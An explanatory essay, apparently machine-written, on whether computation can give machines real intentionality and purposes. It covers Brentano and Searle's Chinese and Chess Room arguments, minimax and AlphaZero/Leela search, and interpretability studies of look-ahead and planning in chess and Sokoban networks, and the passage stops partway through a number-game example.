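# Whether computation can give a machine real purposes and thoughts about things

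## What aboutness, purpose and formal rules are

A chess engine is a computer program that takes a chess position and returns a move. It tries out sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to, and chooses the move with the best prospects. Programmers and spectators alike tend to say that certain symbols inside the computer stand for the pieces, and that the engine wants to win or, at a given moment, wants the bishop. Philosophers of mind have disagreed for decades about whether either claim is literally true.

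The remark about symbols concerns meaning, since it takes a pattern of voltages in a chip to be about a knight on a square. The remark about winning concerns purpose. Many people's first reaction is that the meaning and the purpose belong to the people who built the engine, and that the engine has them only in a manner of speaking. These are two different claims, and much of the dispute is about which of them, if either, applies to each remark.

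### Intentionality

Philosophers call aboutness intentionality. A belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg isn't about anything (Dennett and Haugeland, *Intentionality*, 1987). The German philosopher Franz Brentano revived the medieval term in 1874. He held that every mental act has an object, so that whoever judges affirms or denies something, and whoever desires desires something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, his passage contains three theses. The first is that mental states point at things other than themselves. The second is that these things have "intentional inexistence", which some scholars take to mean that the object lies within the mind and others that it need not exist. The third is that all mental states have intentionality and nothing else does.

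Many philosophers reject that last thesis. If true, it would settle the question about the engine, since Brentano added that no physical phenomenon has anything like intentionality. John Searle, whose work set the terms of much of the debate about machines, holds that some anxiety is about nothing in particular, as Jafarov (2019) explains in *Intentionality and Perception*. So for Searle, not every mental state has intentionality. He also holds that brains are physical things that produce it.

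Intentionality is strange because its objects need not exist. Nobody can sit next to a person who does not exist, but people have believed in Poseidon, and a chess player can want a checkmate that never happens. The player wants the checkmate itself, not the idea of it, which the player already has. Dennett and Haugeland make the same point with a two-ton diamond. "Pointing" is also a metaphor. A bus heads for the station by moving toward it, but when an astronomer thinks of a star in the Andromeda galaxy, to take Jafarov's example, nothing travels between them.

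Intentionality, or aboutness, can be confused with intention and with intensionality. Intending to do something is only one kind of intentional state. A fear of snakes is about snakes, but someone can have it without intending anything. Whether a chess engine's symbols have intentionality is therefore a different question from whether the engine moves its pieces on purpose. Intensionality is a feature of sentences. Most sentences stay true when one name for a thing replaces another. If Cicero was an orator, then so was Tully, because they were the same man. But "Tom believes that Cicero denounced Catiline" is intensional, because replacing "Cicero" with "Tully" could make it false if Tom has never heard that they were the same man. Reports of beliefs and desires are often intensional, which is one reason people confuse the two words, but some sentences that don't mention minds are intensional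 too. "Eight is necessarily greater than seven" is true, but replacing "eight" with "the number of the planets" can make it false, since there might have been only six planets.

### A thirsty person, a French sentence and a lawn

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compares three remarks. A person who has drunk nothing all day says "I am thirsty". Another says that a lawn is thirsty because it hasn't been watered for a week. A third explains that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty".

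The first remark is true because the speaker has a feeling, and that feeling has intentionality because it involves a desire to drink. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality, which the person has regardless of how other people use or describe her. The French sentence also literally has a meaning, but the same words could have meant something else or nothing at all. They mean what they do because French speakers use them to express what they think and feel, so the sentence's intentionality is real but derived from theirs.

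People call a lawn thirsty when it lacks water because a person who lacked water would be thirsty. Searle calls this "as-if intentionality" and warns that it is not a kind of intentionality. He treats talk of a thermostat "perceiving" a change in temperature the same way. He doesn't object to such talk as long as nobody takes it literally.

In 1999 Searle wrote in The New York Review of Books about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. He said the programmers use its symbols to represent positions and moves, but the symbols mean nothing to the machine and could just as well represent dance steps or baseball plays. In the 1992 book's terms, the symbols have derived intentionality. A given symbol literally stands for a knight because of how the programmers use it.

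Searle's scheme puts the engine's "wanting" to win in the same class as the lawn's "thirst". Using a thing in a certain way can give it a meaning, but it is hard to see how use could give it a desire. If I write "I want to win" on a card, the card carries a sentence about wanting but still wants nothing. On Searle's division, then, it is true that the engine's symbols stand for pieces, because the programmers gave them that meaning, but it is false, taken literally, that the engine wants to win.

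Searle does not always separate the metaphorical from the observer-relative. In the 1999 article he allows that a chess machine is more intelligent than Kasparov in a "metaphorical or observer-relative sense", as though the two adjectives meant the same thing. An observer-relative feature is one that a thing has only in relation to some observer's attitudes or uses. One of Searle's own examples is being a dollar bill, and some pieces of paper are literally dollar bills.

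Not everyone accepts the division. Dennett, in particular, denies that there is a deep difference between the real cases and the as-if ones.

### Three things that "intrinsic" can mean

In *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, the philosopher Ronald Endicott (1996) complained of an "exasperating proliferation of meanings" in Searle's use of "intrinsic". Endicott's list includes being fixed by lower-level properties, being definable in a certain vocabulary, and simply being real. For aboutness in machines, a different division matters more. Someone who calls a state's aboutness intrinsic may mean that it does not depend on any observer, that it is not borrowed from the aboutness of something else (usually called original intentionality), or that it does not depend on the state's history or its relations to other things.

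A feature can be independent of observers and still depend on relations to other things. The moon has its mass whatever else is around it, but it is a satellite only because it orbits the earth. It orbited the earth before there were any observers, so being a satellite doesn't depend on anyone regarding it as one.

Aboutness can also depend on a relation to something else without being borrowed from an interpreter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ava, who believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a socialist. On one common view, Ava could not have had that belief if Jospin had never existed, so it depends on some relation between her and a man she may never have met. That does not mean it depends on someone interpreting her. Searle rejects this view of what beliefs contain, but he says his distinctions hold even if it is right. By "intrinsic" he means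 real aboutness, as opposed to as-if or derived aboutness.

Independence of observers and being unborrowed are different properties, though they are harder to separate and people often treat them as one. Suppose a woman overhears a stranger mention Catiline, knows nothing else about him, and wonders whether he is still alive. Her wondering is about Catiline. On a widely held account of names, that is only because the people she picked up the name from were already talking about him, so in a clear sense she has borrowed the aboutness. Yet nobody has to interpret her, or use her for anything, for her wondering to be about him.

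These differences affect what an argument about machines can prove. Suppose a chess engine's states are about chess positions only because of how the engine was built or trained. Then their aboutness is not intrinsic in the way the moon's mass is. This leaves open whether their aboutness is borrowed and whether it depends on an observer.

Searle also argued, in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990), that we can make sense of intrinsic intentionality only as something that could in principle become conscious. If he is right, asking whether an engine has intrinsic intentionality partly means asking whether it could be conscious. "Original" is the better word for anyone who wants to leave the question of consciousness for later.

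### Syntax, semantics and formal systems

Searle complained that Deep Blue merely shuffled symbols. Syntax is the part of a symbol system that one can describe without mentioning meaning, namely the shapes of the symbols and the rules for turning one arrangement into another. Semantics is what the symbols mean or refer to.

A person can apply a syntactic rule without knowing what its symbols mean. For example, a rule for pairs of numerals from 1 to 8 might allow one pair to be replaced with another if one numeral changes by one and the other by two, with both staying in that range. Under this rule, 33 can become 45, 41, 25, 21, 54, 52, 14 or 12. A clerk with a printed table of the permitted replacements could apply the rule without knowing how to count.

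In one semantics for the system, the first numeral gives a column of a chessboard and the second a row, so the pair 33 names a square and the rule describes how a knight moves. In another, the pairs name tiles on a dance floor and the rule gives the permitted steps. The clerk does the same work in both cases.

A system like this is formal, which means that the only things that matter about its tokens are which ones count as the same and what the rules allow one to do with them. The tokens can therefore be made of almost anything. Chess players rely on this when they replace a missing pawn with a bottle top, and so do computer designers. The mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that only rewrites 0s and 1s on a tape and shifts the tape one square at a time, following a list of instructions. Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) collects other writers' suggestions for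 what could serve as the 0s and 1s, including voltages, the positions of cogs, water in pipes, an arrangement of cats, mice and cheese, and a group of pigeons trained to peck in the right order.

The tokens of a formal system only have to differ from one another and change as the rules require. A carburettor is more limited in what it can be made of. Brass or steel will do, but Searle observes that nobody could make one out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect.

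### Goals, functions and whose they are

A system is goal-directed when it works toward a certain outcome and adjusts when conditions change. A thermostat that holds a room at twenty degrees runs the heating longer if somebody opens a window. A thing's function is what it is for, as distinct from everything else it does. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function.

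A thing can easily be for something without pursuing a goal, or the reverse. A thermostat with a broken wire is still for controlling the temperature, although it no longer adjusts anything. A mouse looking for cheese has a goal, but it is not for anything unless somebody keeps it for a purpose.

A function also doesn't require anyone to have aimed at it. Searle's example is a plant that turns its leaves to the sun. A growth hormone makes the leaves turn, the turning increases photosynthesis, and plants that do this are more likely to survive and reproduce. This is a good functional explanation of why such plants exist, but on Searle's account the plant does not turn its leaves in order to survive.

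An artefact's function generally comes from people. Dennett and Haugeland describe an American drinks machine with a device for accepting quarters. The device sometimes accepts a worthless slug, which is a mistake only because its makers and owners meant it to detect quarters. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where its new owners use it to accept quarter-balboas. The device cannot tell the two coins apart, because for some years American mints struck the quarter-balboa from the same stock as the quarter. Accepting an American quarter is now an error, although nothing inside the machine has changed and the quarter puts the device into the same internal state as before.

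A purpose is a system's own if the system has it regardless of what anybody made it for or does with it, unlike a purpose assigned from outside, such as the coin detector's. The mouse's interest in the cheese is its own, whereas the mousetrap's purpose is the householder's. Dennett and Haugeland call a chess computer's goal of beating its opponent "artificial, derived", while setting out a view of artefacts that they go on to attack. This description is compatible with the earlier comparison of the engine's wanting to the lawn's thirst. The engine is literally for winning, because its makers gave it that purpose, but saying that it wants to win ascribes a state of mind to it. An engine also adjusts its play to whatever its opponent does, so it may count as goal-directed even if it wants nothing.

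Whether following formal rules can give a system aboutness is a separate question from whether it can give a system a purpose. A map of California is about California but doesn't aim at anything. A plant turns its leaves to the light, but it is at least doubtful that anything in the plant is about the light. Desire involves both, since wanting to win means having a purpose and being in a state that is about winning. If rule-following cannot give a game-playing engine's states any aboutness of their own, it cannot by itself make the engine want to win, though it might still give the engine a goal.

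## How chess programs choose their moves

A clerk could make legal knight moves by following a table of permitted replacements, but the table wouldn't show which moves are good. A chess engine also needs rules for choosing among legal moves. Programmers wrote those rules by hand for decades, but in today's strongest engines many of them come from training.

### From a position to a tree

A chess program can store the board as a list of 64 numbers, one for each square. In one simple scheme, 0 stands for an empty square, 1 for a white pawn, 2 for a white knight and so on, with negative numbers for the black pieces. Because the legal moves depend on more than where the pieces stand, the program must also record whose turn it is, which castling moves remain possible and whether a pawn can capture en passant. It must also track how often the position has already occurred, since repetition can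 lead to a draw.

A routine called the move generator turns this record into a list of legal moves. For a knight, it applies the clerk's rule and leaves out squares that hold a piece of the same colour. For a rook, it steps along rows and columns until it meets an obstacle. It then discards any move that would leave the mover's own king under attack. The generator does not rank the moves.

The program builds a game tree by applying the generator to the position on the board, then to each position that results, and so on. The current position is the root, the moves are branches, and the positions where the program stops are leaves. Programmers measure depth in half-moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black count as two. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) conservatively estimates that a position has 20 legal moves on average. At that rate, the tree has 160,000 leaves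 after four half-moves and about 4 × 10^15 after twelve. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10^47. No engine can follow every line to the end of the game, so engines have to judge most positions while the game is still undecided.

### Scoring a position

The evaluation function is a formula that takes a position and returns a number, which is positive if the position favours the engine's side. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the one that Stockfish, an open-source engine, used when it won a leading computer championship in 2016. Stockfish's programmers had chosen a long list of features, including the pieces on each side, how freely they could move, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. The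 score was the sum of these features, each multiplied by a weight that the programmers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

A toy version might count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and add 0.1 for each extra legal move a side has over its opponent. A side with equal material and three extra moves would then score +0.3, while a side a pawn down and otherwise level would score −1.

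A formula like this gives misleading results in the middle of an exchange. If the program stops just after its queen has taken a defended pawn, the count includes the extra pawn but not the recapture that will take the queen. Stockfish therefore applied its formula only to quiet positions. If captures or checks were pending, it first played them out in a short extra search called a quiescence search.

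### A small tree

Suppose the engine can play A or B, the opponent has two replies to each, and the engine scores the position after each reply. The scores are +0.3 and +0.5 after B, and −1 and +9 after A. Perhaps A sets a trap, and the opponent loses a queen if they miss it but wins a pawn if they see it.

The engine plays B, even though the highest score in the tree lies beneath A, because it uses a rule called minimax. Each position gets the score of the best position for the engine that can be reached in one move if it is the engine's turn, and the worst if it is the opponent's. A therefore scores −1 and B scores +0.3, so the engine chooses B. If it had averaged the scores of the opponent's replies instead, A would have scored +4 and B +0.4, and it would have chosen A. Minimax in effect assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, as measured by the engine's own scores.

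A third possible move, C, would let the engine give checkmate on its next turn whatever the opponent replies, so the mate would come on the third half-move. The program scores a checkmate without using its evaluation formula. It takes a number far larger than any the formula can return, say 10,000, and subtracts the number of half-moves needed to reach the mate, which gives 10,000 − 3 = 9,997.

| Move | After first reply | After second reply | Minimax value |
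|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +9 | −1 |
| B | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| C | 9,997 | 9,997 | 9,997 |

When C is available, the engine plays it. The subtraction makes a quick mate score higher than a slow one. Without it, all forced mates would tie, and the program could keep choosing a line that delayed the mate.

### Branches that the search can skip

An engine can reach the minimax choice without evaluating every leaf. Suppose again that C is left out, and that the program examines B first and scores it +0.3. It then turns to A and finds that one reply leads to −1. The opponent can hold A to −1 or less, whatever the other reply is worth, so A cannot beat B. The program therefore skips the other reply, which leads to +9.

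This shortcut is the alpha-beta cut-off. Alpha is the best score the engine can already guarantee, here +0.3, and beta is the corresponding limit for the opponent. The program abandons a branch once it finds that one of the players would avoid it. The cut-off by itself never leads the engine to a worse move than full minimax would choose.

The amount of work saved depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. If it had started with A, it would have had to examine both replies to find that A is worth −1, and then both replies to B, without skipping any. In the best case, when the program always tries the strongest move first, the number of leaves falls to about twice the square root of the total. For twelve half-moves with 20 choices at each, that means 128 million leaves instead of four million billion.

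Stockfish therefore used many techniques to guess which moves were good. It ran a shallow search and used the results to order the moves for a deeper one. It also kept a table of positions it had already scored, since different sequences of moves often lead to the same position. Some of the other techniques that Silver and colleagues list are riskier. For example, Stockfish searched unpromising moves less deeply, so it could miss a good move that only a deeper search would reveal.

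Deep Blue, which won the 1997 match, had a very similar design. According to Searle's article in The New York Review of Books, it examined 200 million positions a second and its scoring function used about 8,000 factors. Press accounts at the time said it looked twelve half-moves ahead, and much further in some positions. At that speed, visiting all four million billion leaves of the twelve-level tree above would have taken almost eight months, so Deep Blue could play at tournament pace only by leaving most of the tree unexamined.

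### Where checkmate occurs in the program

The aim of winning appears mainly in two places in a classical engine's code. The first is a test for checkmate. When the move generator returns an empty list, the program checks whether the king is under attack. If it is, the position is checkmate, and if not, it is stalemate and scores 0. The second is the large number that the program assigns to checkmate. The rest of the search only compares numbers, and it would compare them the same way whatever they measured.

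Reversing the sign of every score and changing nothing else shows this. The replies to A are now worth +1 and −9, those to B −0.3 and −0.5, and those to C −9,997. Minimax therefore values A at −9, B at −0.5 and C at −9,997, so the engine plays B instead of C, which forces mate. Suppose there were also a move D after which every legal reply checkmated the engine. A mate on the second half-move would now score 10,000 − 2 = 9,998, so the engine would play D.

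The program also uses the reversed scores to predict the opponent's replies, so it treats the opponent as trying not to give mate. It therefore looks for positions in which the opponent has no choice but to give mate. Chess problemists call this a selfmate, and the altered program would search for one as deeply and accurately as it had searched for wins.

That a minus sign can reverse the engine's direction shows that its method of search is separate from what the search is for. It doesn't show that the engine never had the aim of winning. A strong player who took a bribe could start playing to lose without learning any new chess, and nobody would conclude that she had never wanted to win before. The reversal leaves open whether the unaltered engine has an aim, and whether its numbers mean anything to it, which Searle denies.

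### Learning to evaluate through self-play

AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues built at DeepMind, used a neural network instead of a hand-written list of chess features. A neural network is a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, or parameters, come from training. The network's input was a stack of 8-by-8 grids. One grid had a 1 wherever the player had a knight and a 0 everywhere else, another marked the opponent's bishops in the same way, and so on. The full stack had 119 grids, including those for seven earlier positions and some information about castling and draws.

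The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability to each possible move, and a value, which estimates how the game will end as a number between −1 and +1. A classical engine uses move-ordering rules in place of the policy and an evaluation function in place of the value.

Training starts with random parameters. The program plays both sides of a game, choosing each move after a search of 800 simulated continuations. When the game ends, the rules of chess supply a result, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to reduce this quantity:

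(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first part is the squared difference between the result and the value v that the network predicted. The second becomes smaller as the policy p comes closer to π, the shares of the search that went to each move. The third penalizes large parameters, θ, and c sets the strength of that penalty. A search usually picks better moves than the policy alone, so the policy improves by imitating it. The better policy then improves the search in the next round of games.

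AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and the full run took nine hours and 44 million games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips and Stockfish on 64 processor threads, so the match did not compare their methods alone.

AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of chess but no strategic advice. The rules specified which moves were legal, when a game was over and who had won. The program therefore still represented checkmate as a test on the position and a number, z, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Reversing the sign of z would train an engine to get itself checkmated. This leaves open whether an engine that learns through self-play acquires a goal of its own.

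### How the network guides the search

Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. Both use a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree one position at a time. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, set out Leela's version. Each run starts at the root and, at every position, follows the move with the highest value of

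Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the positions evaluated so far that follow from the move, from the point of view of the player making it. P is the probability that the policy gave the move before any search. n is the number of earlier runs that followed this move, and N is the total number of such runs for all the moves available in the position. c controls how much the program explores, and in Leela it rises slowly as the search goes on.

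Q favours moves that have done well so far. The other term favours moves that the policy rated highly but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as n grows. Take a position with three moves after 100 runs, and let c be 1:

| Move | Q | P | n | cP√N / (1 + n) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10 | 0.6 | 79 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| Y | 0.05 | 0.3 | 19 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| Z | −0.40 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.333 | −0.067 |

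The next run follows Y, although X has the better average so far. But if time ran out now, Leela would play X, because it plays the move with the most visits.

When a run reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. Leela's value output gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The program subtracts the probability of a loss from that of a win and carries the result back up the path, updating each Q along it. It flips the sign at every half-move because what is good for one player is bad for the other. If a run reaches checkmate or a draw, the program uses the exact result instead of the network's estimate.

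With enough runs, averaging avoids the trap A, as minimax does, because the program uses the same formula to choose the opponent's replies, from the opponent's point of view. The two replies to A average +4 if counted equally, but as the runs accumulate, most of them follow the reply that refutes the trap, and the average sinks towards −1. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging also suits neural networks, because their errors tend to cancel out over many positions, whereas minimax can pass a single large error up to the root. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search towards far fewer moves.

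### The strongest engines today

Most strong engines have since replaced hand-written evaluation but kept the tree search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) explains that they now evaluate positions with a small network called an NNUE ("efficiently updated neural network"). A single move changes only a few squares, so the program can adjust its previous calculation without starting again, which keeps the search fast. Stockfish adopted an NNUE in 2020.

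Monroe and colleagues write that Stockfish is generally considered the strongest engine, with Leela often a close second. They gave Leela a new network, a transformer, of the kind used in language models. This raised its Elo rating by more than 100 points, enough for an expected score of about 64 per cent against the older version. Versions of Leela with the new network beat Stockfish in the final of the TCEC Cup 11, a knockout tournament, and won two other events.

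Both engines therefore combine a search that people programmed with evaluations learned in training. A network can also play without any search if the program takes the move that the policy gives the highest probability. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of Leela's networks reached a rating above 2,600 this way on the website Lichess. The network might rely on a huge stock of rules of thumb about the current position, or training might have produced some form of look-ahead inside it that nobody programmed.

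### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

Jenner and colleagues looked for signs that a 15-layer chess transformer represents future moves. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads pass information between squares.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that each had a single winning first move. They kept the 22,500 or so that this network solved but a weaker one did not, since simple rules of thumb were less likely to solve those. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. Like C in the small tree, the knight move leads to mate on the third half-move, but here the network receives only the starting position and has to choose in a single pass.

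In the first experiment, the researchers made a small change to each puzzle position so that the winning move was no longer best. They ran the network on both versions, then reran it on the original while overwriting the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered version. If the network now gave the winning move a lower probability, it must have been using information held at that square. At layer 10, overwriting the square where the piece would land on the third half-move reduced the log odds of the winning move by an average of 1.88, enough to cut its probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the one changed in the altered version and the one where the first move lands, produced an average reduction of 0.55.

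They also found an attention head that often carries information from the landing square of the third half-move back to that of the first. They set the one number that controls this connection to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the right move by over 1.5, enough to lower its probability from 50 to 18 per cent. Setting the other 4,095 numbers in the same head to zero had a much smaller effect.

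In a third experiment, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate model, to predict the landing square of the third half-move from the network's activations. It was right 92 per cent of the time. Probes trained on a network with random parameters were right 15 per cent of the time, so the probe was not computing the answer by itself.

These results make it unlikely that the network uses only rules of thumb about the current position, at least in these puzzles, but they don't show what procedure it follows. The researchers chose positions where look-ahead was most likely, so the network may not look ahead in ordinary play. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply was to the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The experiments also followed only one line of play, whereas a tree search compares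 several.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found 609 positions in which a chess network gave each of two first moves a probability of about a half. Overwriting the landing square of the third half-move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the network's choice depends on the later consequences of both moves. Cruz also found traces of the fifth half-move and, much more faintly, of the seventh. Some components mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, and others when it did not. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

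The network can find the right line and still not play it. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would have chosen if its processing had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, and a probe could predict the third half-move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and most of the puzzles required a sacrifice.

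To test whether caution was the cause, the researchers altered the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change fixed 519 failures and caused 129 new ones. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the positions where the network had been too cautious, the search gave an average of 93 per cent of its visits to the right move, so training on these positions would not have encouraged the extra caution. The habit of safe play probably helps the network in most games, and it carries over to positions where it does harm.

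### Concepts that nobody programmed

Researchers have also looked inside networks for more general chess knowledge. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reviews several of these studies. In 2022 McGrath and colleagues showed that AlphaZero's network comes to represent familiar concepts such as the bishop pair, the advantage of having both bishops, although it never trained on human games. In 2024 Karvonen studied a network trained only on written lists of moves. Its activations contained the position of the pieces, and it used this information to choose moves.

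Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players did not already have, and picked positions to illustrate the ones they found. Four top grandmasters got better at solving such positions during the study. The sample is small, but the improvement is some evidence that the researchers had found usable chess knowledge rather than a statistical oddity of the network. The newer network that Monroe and colleagues designed makes this kind of search easier because researchers can trace a pattern of activation to particular squares. For instance, they found patterns that respond to forks and pins and are strongest on the squares involved.

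### Plans in a box-pushing game

The best evidence of planning inside a game-playing network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. It had no tree search and no explicit model of what its moves would do. They would count the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on the results.

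The researchers trained simple probes to read, from the activations for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than ones that received only the picture of the board. When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. If they made the player stand still for five steps, the routes became more accurate, even though nothing on the board had changed.

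Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plans. They designed 200 levels in which the player could take a short path or a long one. They altered the activations along the short path by adding the pattern that the probes associated with never stepping there. At the start of the long path, they added the pattern for stepping onto it. The player then solved the level by the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer they altered. With random patterns of a similar size, it did so in about 30 per cent. In another 200 levels, they tried to make the player push a box along a longer route and succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random patterns.

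There is therefore strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them, but the evidence that it evaluates them is weaker because it comes largely from examples where the network seems to discard a bad route. Planning of this kind also has a limited range. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a Sokoban network that failed on a 40-by-40 level because its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares.

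### From causal role to meaning

A probe by itself shows only that somebody could read a future move from the network's activations. The network might not use that information, just as a tree doesn't use its rings to track its age, even though a forester can. Interventions test whether the network uses it. If changing an internal state in a particular way changes the behaviour as predicted, and random changes of the same size mostly do not, then the state helps to cause the behaviour. In these networks, some of the states that correspond to later moves help to determine the next one.

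The experiments do not settle whether those states are about the later moves. The researchers called a pattern "rook to h4" because they compared it with a chessboard. The network's squares, like the clerk's numerals, could equally stand for something else, such as tiles on a dance floor, and every intervention would have the same result.

However, the pattern corresponds to the landing square of the third half-move, not to a random square, and would do so even if nobody examined the network. The interventions therefore limit what the state could be about. Philosophers disagree over whether matching later moves and helping to produce the present one is enough to make a state about anything, and more experiments of this kind would not settle the disagreement. The same difficulty arises with brains. A surgeon who makes a patient's hand move by stimulating her cortex has found a cause of the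 movement, but needs a further argument to show that the cells represent the hand.

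## Whether rule-following alone can give symbols meaning

Searle has an argument that applies to every program at once, however it chooses its moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the version he published in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal. They work on symbols according to the symbols' shapes.
2. Minds have contents. Beliefs and desires are about things.
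3. Syntax is not the same thing as semantics, and is not by itself sufficient for it.
4. Therefore no program is by itself sufficient for a mind.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If some program were sufficient for a mind, it would also be sufficient for contents, since minds have them. But a program is only syntax, so syntax would then be sufficient for semantics, which contradicts the third premise.

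In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) accepts that machines can think, since he counts the brain as a machine, and he allows that people might one day build a thinking machine out of some other chemistry. He denies only that running the right program is enough to make something think.

Few people reject the premise that minds have contents. According to Dietrich's *Semantics and the Computational Paradigm in Cognitive Psychology*, the philosopher Stephen Stich argued in 1983 that scientific psychology should do without contents, though he thought them useful in everyday life. Most of the dispute is about the other two premises.

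### The Chess Room and the Chinese Room

In his 1999 article in The New York Review of Books, Searle supported the third premise with what he called the Chess Room. Someone locks a man who cannot play chess in a room and gives him symbols that mean nothing to him but represent positions on a chessboard. He looks up what to do in a book, which is the program, and passes other symbols back out. If the program is good enough, he wins games. The people outside say he understands chess, but they are wrong. The man does everything a computer does when it runs the program. So if running it does not make him understand chess, Searle argues, no other computer can understand chess "solely on that basis".

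In 1948 Turing had already described something similar, a chess program for a "paper machine", meaning a person following written instructions. The operator did not need to know that a string such as "N–QB7" was a chess move, or even that there was a game.

At one position a second, the man would need more than six years to do what the chess computer Deep Blue did in one second. Daniel Dennett thinks speed matters because a system too slow to cope with its surroundings is not intelligent. Tim Maudlin disagrees. In support of his view, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that meeting aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages.

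The Chess Room is a variation on Searle's Chinese Room of 1980. Researchers at Yale had written programs that answered questions about simple stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. Some people said the programs understood the stories. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with batches of Chinese characters and a set of rules in English for matching them by shape. In the scenario, nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions in English equally well, but he understands only the English ones.

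In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed Searle's Chinese room scenario as science fiction, since no program could converse that well. Programs now converse fluently in Chinese, but this does not refute Searle, who assumed from the start that the answers would be perfect.

### Why Searle thinks neural networks change nothing

In the 1999 article, Searle said that neural networks make no difference, although they do not look much like rule books. His reason was the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a simple symbol-manipulating machine can solve any problem that a definite step-by-step procedure can solve. Such a machine could therefore compute whatever a network computes.

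He hardly needs the thesis for Leela's network, since it already runs as a program on ordinary digital chips. The man in the Chess Room could run it too, using a book that listed the network's parameters. He would multiply and add for a very long time and pass out the symbol with the highest number beside it, without ever learning that the numbers had anything to do with chess. So if the Chess Room shows that Deep Blue did not understand chess, it shows the same about Leela.

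But two systems can compute the same moves and still differ in ways that matter for meaning. Someone who thinks content depends on how a system's parts are organised, or on how it learned, can accept Searle's point about computing power and still treat networks differently. The philosopher Andy Clark agreed that the Yale programs knew nothing about restaurants, but thought Searle was wrong about networks because they have a more flexible inner structure.

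Paul and Patricia Churchland made a related reply in 1990. They agreed that the man in the Chinese Room understands nothing, but pointed out that a brain has a vast number of cells working at once. They thought a fairer comparison would have many people in the room, each doing a tiny part of the work, and nobody would expect any of them to follow the conversation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* recounts that Searle answered by imagining a gymnasium full of English speakers working in parallel. He thought it obvious that they would not understand Chinese, either individually or as a group. In 1980 he had said the same about a man operating the valves in a set of water pipes that copies the brain of a Chinese speaker connection by connection.

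The Churchlands imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see them. The example shows that we can learn little about a strange system from the fact that nothing seems to be happening in it. This weakens the claim that the gymnasium obviously does not understand Chinese, though it does not show that the gymnasium does.

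### A number game

There is a way to support the third premise without relying on intuitions about rooms. Two players take turns to pick a number from 1 to 9, and nobody can pick a number that has already gone. The first player to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Now arrange the numbers in a magic square:

| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

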